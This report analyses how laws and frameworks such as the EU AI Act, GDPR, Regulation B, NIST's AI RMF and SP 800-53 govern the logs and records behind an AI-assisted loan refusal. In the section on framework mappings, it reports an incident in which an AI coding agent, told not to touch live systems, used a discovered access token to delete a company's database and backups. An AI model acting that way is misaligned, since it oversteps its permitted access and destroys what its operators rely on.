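Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to hand over its logs.

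It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The EU postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III. The courier would have trouble either way, because the lender made its decision before August 2026 and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act.

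The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more useful to the courier because it has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22, Dun and Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. Austrian authorities and courts agreed that the company had to explain, but the parties disagreed over how much it had to disclose and whether it could withhold trade secrets.

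The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

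A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The Houston teachers' ruling, by contrast, did not require disclosure of the trade secrets.

For the van loan, the lender might say that the score would have been 645 instead of 612 if the courier had not been overdrawn in the past year. To calculate that, the lender has to run the old scoring model on an altered copy of the courier's file. If analysts have overwritten the model, the lender may owe an explanation it can no longer produce. The ruling set no retention period, and the GDPR does not list old models among the things a company must keep.

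The GDPR right to this information mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but a loan officer confirmed the courier's refusal. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The courier could make a similar argument about the model's recommendation if the officer routinely accepted its recommendations. To rebut that argument, the lender would want a record of what the officer read, but Article 12 does not clearly require it to keep one.

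Article 86 covers any decision made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, not only fully automated ones. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) nevertheless treats whether it applies to partly automated decisions as an open question. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition of an explanation carries over to the AI Act. It also wants EU guidelines that link explanations to enforcement, so that people can act on what they learn.

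Neither right helps much if the records are gone. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in Rijkeboer (2009). A resident of Rotterdam asked the city who had received his personal data over the previous two years, but the city could answer for only one because it had deleted the older records. The Court held that keeping records of recipients for one year was not a fair balance if the city kept the underlying data for much longer, unless storing those records longer would be an excessive burden. The case concerned lists of recipients under an older privacy law, not credit models, but the courier could use its reasoning against a lender that kept the 612 for years and deleted everything needed to explain it.

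### Credit and hiring records in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but its credit rules have long required lenders to give reasons and keep records. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

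The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The regulation's official commentary covers a case much like the courier's, in which a score falls in a band that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and the lender refuses after a further assessment. The reasons must then come from both stages, so the lender would need to know what had lowered the score to 612 and what had counted against the courier afterwards. Copying the language model's paragraph into the letter would be risky, since the paragraph may leave out what led to the answer.

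Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice and the reasons. For consumer credit, the lender must keep these records for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The duty clearly covers the bank statements, and it probably covers the model's recommendation because the officer used it. It is harder to say whether the prompt counts as information or as part of the lender's method. The duty covers information about an application, so it does not clearly extend to a working copy of the scoring model.

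The commentary also allows a lender with a computerised system to discard its copy of a document, such as a refusal letter, if it can regenerate all the relevant information promptly. This makes sense when software fills in the letter from a database, but it would be reckless when a language model writes the text.

Since 1 October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for a particular employer. The rules also apply when the software only assists a human decision, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter confirm each rejection.

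California's previous retention period was two years, and the general federal minimum for private employers' hiring records is one year. The longer period helps only if the employer can get the data, so after the Workday dispute an employer would be wise to sign a contract that entitles it to a copy.

The California regulations also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to an employer's defence against a discrimination claim. An employer that wants to rely on its tests therefore has a reason to preserve and disclose them, which conflicts with the advice to put lawyers in charge of testing so that the results stay privileged.

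### Banks and medicines manufacturers

In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. They asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

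In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not a binding rule. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. If the courier's lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover the scoring model that produced the 612 but not the language model that recommended refusal. The bank would still have to manage the language model's risks, but it would have no specific instructions on what to document.

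Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, chose a broader scope for its guideline E-23, which it published in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks and insurers and expressly covers AI. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models and manage each one from its design and data through review, use and monitoring to retirement. A lender that follows it should at least know when and why it replaced a scoring model. E-23 leaves much of the detail to each institution's judgement of risk and does not set a retention period for individual loan records.

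The EU's draft Annex 22, part of its rules for manufacturing medicines, is much stricter about which models a company may use. It covers AI in critical tasks that directly affect patient safety, medicine quality or data integrity. A model for such a task must be static, meaning it does not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models should not perform critical tasks, but they may help with other work if a qualified person checks that the output is suitable.

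Under the draft, a manufacturer that uses a model to reject damaged tablets would have to record which features led to the model's decisions during testing. Where applicable, it would also have to log how confident the model was in each decision. The manufacturer would have to restrict access to the test data and keep an audit trail of who opened or changed it.

This approach makes exact replay much easier if the manufacturer preserves the model. In lending, it would allow a fixed scoring model but not a language model. The reasoning is now slightly out of date, because engineers have shown since the European Commission published the draft in July 2025 that a language model can give identical outputs with modest overhead. Manufacturers may still have good reasons to avoid language models in critical work, such as confident mistakes, but variation between runs is no longer a sufficient reason.

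The consultation on Annex 22 closed on 7 October 2025, and the text remains a draft. Existing rules require manufacturers to keep the records of each batch, whether or not they use AI.

### The van loan in month fourteen

The table compares the minimum periods with the fourteen months the courier took to complain. An organisation may keep records for longer than the minimum, so "no" means only that the rule does not require it to keep them for fourteen months.

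| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Still guaranteed at month 14? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | Six months, unless another law provides otherwise | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documents | Ten years from the system's launch | Yes, for a recent system | Same dates |
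| US Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months from the notice | Yes | In force |
| US Regulation B, business credit | The same | 12 months from the notice, with a shorter period for some larger businesses | No | In force |
| California employment rules | Applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data | Four years | Yes | In force since October 2025 |
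| US federal employment rules | Private employers' hiring records | One year | No | In force |
| EU rules for medicines | Batch records | Five years from release, or one year after expiry if that is later | Yes | In force, with Annex 22 in draft |
| UN Regulation 157 | Events in automated lane-keeping | Room for 2,500 entries, about six months of use | No | In force |
| US model risk guidance and Canada's E-23 | Documents about models | No fixed period for individual decisions | No | US guidance revised in April 2026. E-23 applies from 1 May 2027 |

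If the AI Act's six-month rule had already applied in October 2025 and the lender had kept its logs only for the minimum period, it could have deleted the entries for the courier's case on 1 April 2026, eight months before the complaint. The technical documentation would still exist, so an expert could read how the lender had meant the system to work. But the expert might not be able to tell whether the model had recommended refusal on the first attempt.

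Under the 25-month rule in Regulation B, a lender that sent its refusal on 1 October 2025 would have to keep the credit file until 1 November 2027. The courier would have eleven months left to ask for it. The file would contain the bank statements and the stated reasons, which would often be enough to find a factual mistake. It might not contain the prompt or the settings, so someone could use it to partly reconstruct the decision but perhaps not to replay it.

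Those 25 months might not apply to the courier. The van is for work, so the loan is probably business credit, in which case the lender could have deleted the file on 1 October 2026, two months before the complaint. If the courier had instead applied for a loan to buy a family car, the file would still exist.

These retention periods are also shorter than the time allowed for bringing a claim. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the courier could still go to court in 2029 over a file that the lender had lawfully deleted in 2026. The lender would then have to defend its reasons without the documents behind them. It therefore has a strong interest in keeping the whole decision record for those five years, even if the law allows it to delete the record sooner.

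The GDPR allows a lender in the EU to store personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Defending possible legal claims can be such a purpose. The lender could set one deletion date for the logs, the prompt and the credit file, based on the time limit for claims, and write down its reasons. It could restrict access to the bank statements once it had finished the ordinary work on the application.

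## What NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks for

Once the lender knows how long to keep its records, it still has to decide which records to create and who is responsible for them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a general guide meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, including lenders, hospitals and carmakers. A 2020 law directed NIST to write it, but following it is voluntary.

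The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Under Map, the lender would work out what its loan system is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it would test and monitor the system. Under Manage, it would decide what to do about the risks, including whether to use the system at all.

These functions contain 72 numbered subcategories, each a short statement of a desired result. Govern 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST stresses that the subcategories are not a checklist, and organisations may select those that suit their needs and resources. A lender can therefore truthfully say it uses the framework after adopting only some of it.

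### Accountable and transparent

The framework lists "accountable and transparent" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST treats it as relevant to all the others. NIST reasons that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, and that accountability requires transparency. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information can range from design decisions and training data to who made later decisions, and when and how they made them. NIST notes that people often need transparency to get redress for an incorrect output.

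The definition doesn't fit the courier perfectly. Under the framework, the loan officer is an end user and the courier is an affected individual, who may not interact with the system. But the courier filled in a form that the language model may have read, which could count as unknowingly interacting with it. On a narrower reading, the lender could meet the definition by making the system transparent to its officer, while telling the courier very little.

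NIST also distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show "what happened", explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. The courier could learn what happened from the stored score, prompt and recommendation. The lender would need to know how its models work to explain how they reached the decision, and it might need to rerun the case with altered facts to interpret the result.

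The framework recommends maintaining the provenance of training data and supporting efforts to trace decisions to parts of that data. The lender might manage this for its own scoring model, but not for a language model it rents. NIST also says to consider the cost of transparency measures and the need to protect proprietary information. The passage does not define accountability, list the contents of a decision record or set a retention period.

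### What fourteen subcategories would leave in the file

The table shows the evidence a conscientious lender might have in December 2026 if it had applied the subcategories most relevant to records. The last column shows whether that evidence concerns the lender as an organisation, its loan system, or the decision to refuse the courier.

| Subcategory | What the lender would do | Evidence for the van loan | Concerns |
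|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.4 | Manage risk through transparent policies and controls | The documentation policy in force in October 2025 | Organisation |
| Govern 1.6 | Keep an inventory of AI systems | An entry for the loan system | System |
| Govern 1.7 | Phase out old systems safely | The rule on what to do with a replaced scoring model | Organisation |
| Govern 2.1 | Document roles and lines of communication | Who was responsible for managing the loan system's risks | Organisation |
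| Govern 4.3 | Enable testing, identification of incidents and information sharing | The procedure for reporting a suspect refusal | Organisation |
| Govern 6.1 | Set policies on risks from suppliers | The policy on renting a language model | Organisation |
| Map 2.3 | Document how it designed its tests and selected data | Why it chose those 500 old applications, and how well they represented self-employed people | System |
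| Measure 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and tools | A description of the 500 applications and the scoring method | System |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system in use | Refusal rates and any warnings from autumn 2025 | System |
| Measure 2.8 | Examine and document risks to transparency and accountability | A warning that officers saw only a one-line summary | System |
| Measure 2.9 | Explain and validate the model, and interpret its output in context | A description of the scoring model, and perhaps an explanation of the 612 | System, possibly the decision |
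| Measure 2.13 | Evaluate how well its tests work | A review of whether agreement with two underwriters was a good measure | System |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitor the system after launch, with provision for appeals, overrides and changes | The plan for handling changes, and a file on the courier's appeal | System, and the decision after an appeal |
| Manage 4.3 | Track and document incidents and errors, and tell those affected | An incident report, if somebody classed the refusal as an error | Possibly the decision |

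None of the fourteen rows explicitly calls for a record of every decision. A lender could have good evidence for nearly every row and still not know which prompt the language model received on 1 October 2025.

The evidence about the organisation and the system could still help the courier. If the problem is that the lender never tested its system on irregular incomes, the explanation of how it chose the test data is more useful than a log of one refusal. Another subcategory, Measure 1.1, covers documenting any risks that the lender will not or cannot measure. A lender that skipped the tests on irregular incomes would then have a written record of the omission.

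The rows that might produce evidence about the decision have limits. A lender could satisfy Measure 2.9 by explaining each output, or just by explaining in general how to read a score. The appeal file under Manage 4.1 would start fourteen months after the refusal, so it could contain only the records that still existed by then. Manage 4.3 applies once somebody has recognised an error, but the courier needs the records to find out whether there was one.

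The framework also leaves some detail to other rules. Under Govern 1.1, organisations understand, manage and document their legal requirements, so a lender that applied it properly would find the retention periods in Regulation B. Under Measure 3.3, people can appeal outcomes, and the organisation uses those appeals to evaluate the system. If self-employed applicants kept winning their appeals, the lender would have a reason to investigate even if the system's average accuracy looked fine.

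### What the Playbook adds

NIST's companion Playbook, which is also voluntary, suggests actions and questions for each subcategory and is much more specific about records than the framework. For subcategory Govern 1.4, the Playbook's page on the first function, *Govern*, suggests a documentation policy that covers the training data, the method, test results, alternatives considered, links to other systems and plans for managing changes. The record of alternatives matters if the courier asks whether the lender considered sending every application with irregular income to an underwriter.

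The Playbook suggests that the inventory in Govern 1.6 include system documentation, links to source code and contact names. A good inventory should let people quickly find details such as when a model was last refreshed. NIST prefers that organisations list every system, because a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. The gaps in the US tax authority's inventory are an example of this problem.

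The suggestions for Govern 1.7 come closest to protecting the evidence behind the 612. NIST warns that deleting a model indiscriminately may be inappropriate because the system could be relevant to a later legal or security investigation. It suggests that organisations decide where and for how long to store retired systems, and that they preserve whatever else someone would need to understand or run a system, such as its predictions, its explanations, the intermediate form of its inputs, and usernames and passwords.

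A lender that did all this in 2025 could probably recalculate the courier's score and test which facts had lowered it, but it could not do the same for the rented language model. NIST lets each organisation set the storage period, so a lender that chose six months would have followed the suggestion and still lost the scoring model before the complaint.

Under Govern 6.1 in the Playbook, organisations can document whether they made a system auditable, for example by logging its processes and outcomes, and whether independent third parties can audit it. These are good questions to put to a supplier before signing a contract. But a lender could document the answers even if both were "no", because the guidance doesn't require the system to be auditable.

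Under Measure 2.8, the Playbook suggests maintaining histories and audit logs so that people can look for possible sources of error, bias or vulnerability. The suggestion doesn't specify what each log entry should contain. The Playbook also suggests keeping statistics on how often staff override the system. If officers had confirmed 4,000 refusals in a row, that statistic would cast doubt on the officer's review of the van loan, but it would not show what that officer had read.

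For Manage 4.3, the Playbook suggests keeping version histories and a database of system changes that records the reason for each change and how staff made, tested and deployed it. These records would help the lender establish which prompt was in use on 1 October if they included the text of each version as well as its number. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar trail of approvals and changes.

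The guidance on tests is less detailed. NIST's *Measure* explains that documenting test sets, metrics and materials makes measurements repeatable, and recommends datasheets and model cards (standard descriptions of datasets and models). But an expert could not rerun the lender's test from a description of the 500 applications. NIST's later drafts on evaluation are much more detailed.

NIST's *Manage* suggests storage in an organised, secure repository that the appropriate staff can access, though a secure repository is not necessarily tamper-evident. The experiment in *Reliable Before Profitable* supports the advice to keep files organised.

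### Provenance and incidents in the Generative AI Profile

NIST expects organisations and sectors to write profiles that adapt the framework to a particular use or technology. In July 2024 it released its own profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main web page, describes the profile as a way to identify the distinctive risks of generative AI and choose actions to manage them.

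The profile improves on the general inventory by suggesting that it include the underlying models, their versions, how the organisation accesses them, data provenance, known problems and who oversees the system. It also suggests a retention policy that preserves test history. For the van loan, if the lender followed this advice and kept old entries, the inventory could show which language model was behind the refusal, even if the courier's file named only the provider. The inventory would be less reliable if the lender changed versions partway through a day or sent some applications to a different model.

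Much of the profile's advice on provenance concerns the origin of content. Watermarks and metadata can help people tell whether AI produced a text or an image and whether anyone has changed it. A watermark in the paragraph of reasons might show that a language model wrote it, but the courier needs to know which bank statements and policy pages the model received before writing it.

The profile also suggests a minimum set of details for incident reports, such as an identifier, the reporter, the date, a description and the effects. These would make reports from different departments easier to compare. The set doesn't include the prompt or the model's settings, and a refusal that nobody questions would not produce a report.

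NIST is still working on the evidence needed after an incident. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The areas for future work include monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities could help when a lender and its provider each tell the courier to get the logs from the other.

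### What NIST's security controls require of a log

NIST had detailed rules for audit logs before it wrote the AI RMF. Its catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, includes a family of controls for audit and accountability. US federal agencies must apply controls from the catalogue to most of their systems, while private companies can adopt them voluntarily. The current edition dates from 2020, and its controls are not specific to AI.

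| Control | What it requires | What the lender would do |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log, and explain why they are adequate for later investigations | Log every model request, recommendation and confirmation, and justify the choice |
| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved | Describe each of those events in the same way |
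| AU-9, protection | Protect logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Stop staff who handle loans from editing the log |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person or process took a specified action | Have each officer sign confirmations with a personal key |
| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a period that the organisation sets in line with its retention policy | Set the period to cover late complaints and lawsuits |
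| AU-12, generation | Make sure the chosen parts of the system can and do create these records | Switch on logging in the search step and the model software as well as the loan database |

An AU-3 record of the loan officer's confirmation might show that a confirmation succeeded on the loan server at 15:42 on 1 October 2025, and that it came from the officer's account at a particular workstation. These facts are precise enough for an auditor to check whether any are missing. The AI RMF has no equivalent list for an AI decision.

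Even so, the record would not show whether the officer had opened the parcel contract. Security staff designed these controls mainly to investigate misuse and intrusions, so a log can fully serve those purposes and still omit the prompt. The lender could add the prompt under AU-2 and AU-3, but it would first have to recognise that an investigator might need it. An optional extension of AU-3 limits the personal information in audit records, which is a good reason to keep the bank statements in a separate file and reference it in the log.

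SP 800-53 also leaves some important choices open. AU-11 has a blank for the retention period, and AU-10 has one for the actions that need irrefutable evidence. NIST's standard selections of controls include AU-10 only for high-impact systems. But an assessor can see whether an organisation has left a blank empty or written "30 days" in it, and has much less to check in a general statement that risk management is transparent.

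The AI RMF and SP 800-53 are only loosely connected. The AI RMF's passage on security refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to its older Risk Management Framework, which agencies use to select controls from SP 800-53. The passage on accountability mentions neither framework. A lender could give the first passage to its security team and the second to its compliance team, and it might not occur to either team to log the prompt.

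NIST is developing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system, so one for language models could require audit records to include the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version. However, the project's stated purpose is security, and securing a loan system is a different task from explaining its refusals. A lender that already uses SP 800-53 can add those fields to its audit records itself.

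### The revision and the new name

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these subjects concerns record-keeping. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post for risk managers, the four functions will remain.

The cuts could still affect records indirectly. The Govern 3 category is about workforce diversity, but it also contains Govern 3.2, which covers defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems. If NIST deleted the whole category without moving Govern 3.2 elsewhere, the framework would lose one of its clearest statements on human oversight. If the revision extends to the Generative AI Profile, NIST may also need a new rationale for some of the advice on provenance, which the profile presents partly as a defence against false information.

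NIST says on its main page that it is revising version 1.0, and in a notice on the Playbook that the Playbook will be updated afterward. According to the blog post, no formal version 1.1 existed in March 2026. Separately from the 2025 order, NIST promises in the framework to hold a review with formal public input no later than 2028. A lender that claims to follow the AI RMF should record which version it used and keep a copy, since it may have to explain a choice from 2025 after NIST has changed the text.

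Anyone looking for newer documents also has to search for "super intelligence" or "SI". In September, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank supervisor, tells examiners that the term covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential, so it is not limited to machines more capable than people.

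NIST modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Searching for only one of the terms could therefore miss either the framework or the recent work on incidents.

### One framework for every sector

A general framework has good reasons to leave out detail. A lender can store the full text of every decision, but a car's software makes many decisions a second and needs a different approach. NIST also recognises that some sectors already have their own documentation, reporting and disclosure requirements. A single retention period would be too short for some sectors and needlessly intrusive for others.

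Detailed requirements can also become outdated. If NIST had listed the contents of a loan record in January 2023, it might have covered the scoring model thoroughly but left out the documents a search step supplies to a language model, and lenders might have treated the list as complete. The general wording has aged better, because "test sets, metrics, and details about the tools" applies to a language model as easily as to a credit formula.

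The main argument against this approach is that outsiders can't tell what a claim to follow the framework means. One lender might preserve its old scoring models and every prompt, while another keeps only a policy document and a list of systems. Both could say they use the AI RMF, and the courier couldn't tell from either statement what evidence the lender had kept. Small companies may also find it harder to turn 72 general outcomes into a list of fields to record than to follow an existing list.

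NIST's own AU-3 weakens the case for leaving out the basic contents of a record. It applies to many kinds of computer system, yet it names six things that a log entry must establish. A similar minimum for AI decisions could include the time, the input, the system version, the output and any human action. Those fields make sense for a refused loan and a rejected job application, and a car could record them for selected events. The case for flexibility is strong for retention periods and the choice of events to record, which could still vary by sector.

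Nobody yet knows how much a minimum list of fields would affect accountability. In 2023 NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives. A lender that expects its records to be embarrassing could fill in five fields carelessly, just as it could write a vague policy, but missing fields would be easier to detect.

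Profiles can add detail for one sector without changing the framework for everyone else. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. A lending profile could specify that lenders record the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version and what the loan officer saw.

Bank supervisors have started to add their own detail. The model risk guidance of April 2026 left out generative AI, but the OCC document gives examiners a sixteen-component framework for assessing generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. One component covers documentation and auditability. The strength of the controls should depend mainly on the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can move money may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. If the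 courier's lender were a national bank, an examiner could use this framework to ask about the language model as well as the score. The framework is guidance for examiners with illustrative considerations, and it does not give the courier a right to see the answers.

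## Where mappings between frameworks and legal duties fail

A lender that follows NIST's framework usually has other documents to follow too, which may include credit law, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard that outside auditors can certify organisations against. Compliance teams usually rely on crosswalks, tables that pair items in one document with items in another, rather than comparing all the texts line by line. When a crosswalk pairs something the lender already does with a legal duty, the lender may assume it has met the duty as well. It could tick every row this way and still have deleted the model that produced the courier's 612.

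### What a row means

To map one document to another, a specialist who knows both usually reads them and lists the items that seem related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a more careful method for NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications. The specialist first records who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of item it pairs, in which direction it runs, and how complete it will be. The specialist then chooses how to describe relationships, compares the items pair by pair, notes the reason for each match, and asks colleagues to review a sample.

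Many existing mappings show only that their makers thought two items were related, without describing how. Scarfone and colleagues call this kind of mapping a concept crosswalk and recommend it mainly for pointing readers to further information.

In a richer mapping, the specialist records whether one item contains the other, equals it, overlaps with it or is unrelated to it. The relationship can depend on whether the specialist compares wording, meaning or results. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two requirements that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording merely overlaps, but their meaning is equal if both documents use the two words for the same people. A specialist can also record that one item supports another.

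| Term | Meaning | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps | The items share some content, and each has content the other lacks | Monitoring a system and logging its events both produce data about its use, but monitoring also needs someone to look at the data |
| Supports | Doing one helps to achieve the other | A list of model versions helps the lender find the one behind the 612 |
| Satisfies | Doing one meets every condition of the other | Keeping a complete credit file for five years satisfies a duty to keep it for twelve months |

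Scarfone and colleagues define no relationship type that means "satisfies". One item "supports" another if it helps to achieve it "in whole or in part", so a small contribution counts. "Equal" comes closest to "satisfies", but Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) warn in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* that using a mapping from NIST's online catalogue does not demonstrate compliance with a document.

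### Rows from the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

NIST's crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 is the simplest kind of mapping. It lists each subcategory beside the numbers and titles of ISO clauses but does not describe how they relate. It matches Govern 1.7, on phasing out AI systems safely, only to clause B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring".

The lender would want to know whether either item obliges it to keep a retired scoring model in case somebody disputes an old decision. Govern 1.7 doesn't mention keeping anything. A lender that switched off the old model, revoked its access to data and securely deleted it could say it had phased the model out safely. The courier's lawyer might reply that under Govern 1.7 retirement must not reduce the organisation's trustworthiness, and that destroying evidence does. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't set a retention period. The ISO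 clause is about running and monitoring a system, so it is unlikely to include a duty to keep one that no longer runs, and its title doesn't suggest one. NIST's Playbook suggests preserving retired systems, but the crosswalk covers only the subcategories, so its readers would miss the advice that could have saved the 612.

Other rows have similar gaps.

| AI RMF subcategory | Subjects of the paired ISO clauses | What a reader might miss |
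|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4, monitoring in use | Monitoring and evaluation, operation, event logs | How long to keep the logs |
| Measure 2.8, risks to transparency and accountability | Development data, effects on people and society, objectives for responsible development and use, risk assessment | Event logs and technical documentation, which have their own ISO clauses |
| Measure 3.3, feedback and appeals | Information for users, external reporting, communication of incidents | Any clause whose title mentions appeals |
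| Manage 4.3, incidents and errors | Management review, information for interested parties, operation | The clause called "Communication of incidents", which NIST pairs with the documentation of test sets instead |

The table also has clerical mistakes. It labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another. A person reading the table would probably notice, but a company that loaded it into compliance software might not.

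### An AI RMF row for Article 12

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Three papers match logging and record-keeping to different parts of NIST's framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) pairs a group of articles that includes Article 12 with the characteristic "accountable and transparent". *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) pairs Articles 11 and 12 with the Map and Measure functions. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) pairs records of a model's training with Govern and Manage. Each choice is defensible, because no subcategory in NIST's framework is about automatic logs.

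The closest match to Article 12's logging requirement is probably Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system in use. The two overlap, but satisfying one does not satisfy the other. A lender that checked its refusal rate every Monday and kept only the weekly totals would be monitoring the system without logging events. If it instead logged every request but never looked at the logs, it would probably meet Article 12 without monitoring the system.

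Staff can calculate refusal rates from logs, so meeting the legal duty to keep logs helps a lender achieve the voluntary monitoring outcome in NIST's framework. But a lender that hoped its work on the framework would also satisfy the law would need monitoring to fulfil the duty to keep logs.

### What gets lost in a pairing

Many crosswalk rows pair an organisation's general process with a duty about one decision. Dhiman explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages AI, while the AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them. Credit law is narrower still, with duties owed to each applicant. For example, a lender may have a policy, written under Govern 3.2, that an officer must review every refusal. A crosswalk may pair this policy with the duty to give applicants specific reasons, but even an excellent review policy doesn't ensure that the refusal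 letter contains any.

A policy may also fail to control what a system does. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms. According to its founder, an AI coding agent deleted the company's main database and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had reportedly been told not to touch live systems, but it found an access token that let it do so. An auditor could have correctly recorded that access rules existed without noticing that the agent could still get into those systems.

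Mappings also often omit how long records must be kept, who can alter them and who may see them. The records row in Dhiman's table and the logging row in Chaturvedi and colleagues' table both cover Article 12, but neither cites the articles that set retention periods. A lender using only those rows could log every event and delete the logs after a month, although the Act will require keeping them for at least six months. Neither row covers who can alter the logs or whether an applicant may see them.

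A crosswalk can also fail to show that one company has the duty and another has the evidence. NIST pairs Govern 6.1, on suppliers, with ISO clauses called "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers", but a lender can't tell from this pairing who keeps which log. Leung and colleagues, who study insurance claims for losses involving AI systems, divide the evidence more precisely. The customer has the requests and responses, the retrieved documents, the calls its own software made and the actions that followed. The vendor has the weights, each version's internal details, the state of its safety filters and its server records.

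Leung and colleagues recommend contracts that require the vendor to disclose model versions, keep its logs, cooperate after an incident and hand over the evidence it holds. If a customer needs that evidence and has no such contract, they count this as a weakness in the customer's own controls. That seems right for the van loan, because the lender, not the courier, chose the supplier. Leung and colleagues think most claims need only a complete, unalterable record of the run, not a preserved copy of the model. If the parties dispute how the model itself behaves, the vendor may also have to preserve that version or give an expert controlled access to it. The courier's question about what really caused the refusal could be such a dispute. Chaturvedi and colleagues assert that accountability most often fails between the deployer and the model's provider, but they give no count of failures.

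Another common mistake is to pair a voluntary outcome with an enforceable duty as if they had the same force. A lender that uses NIST's framework can leave out Measure 2.4, but once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. The documents also define risk differently. Under NIST's framework, the lender might test its loan system, conclude that the remaining risk is modest and log less. The system would still be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Dhiman therefore advises companies to record both conclusions and not let a favourable measurement replace the legal category.

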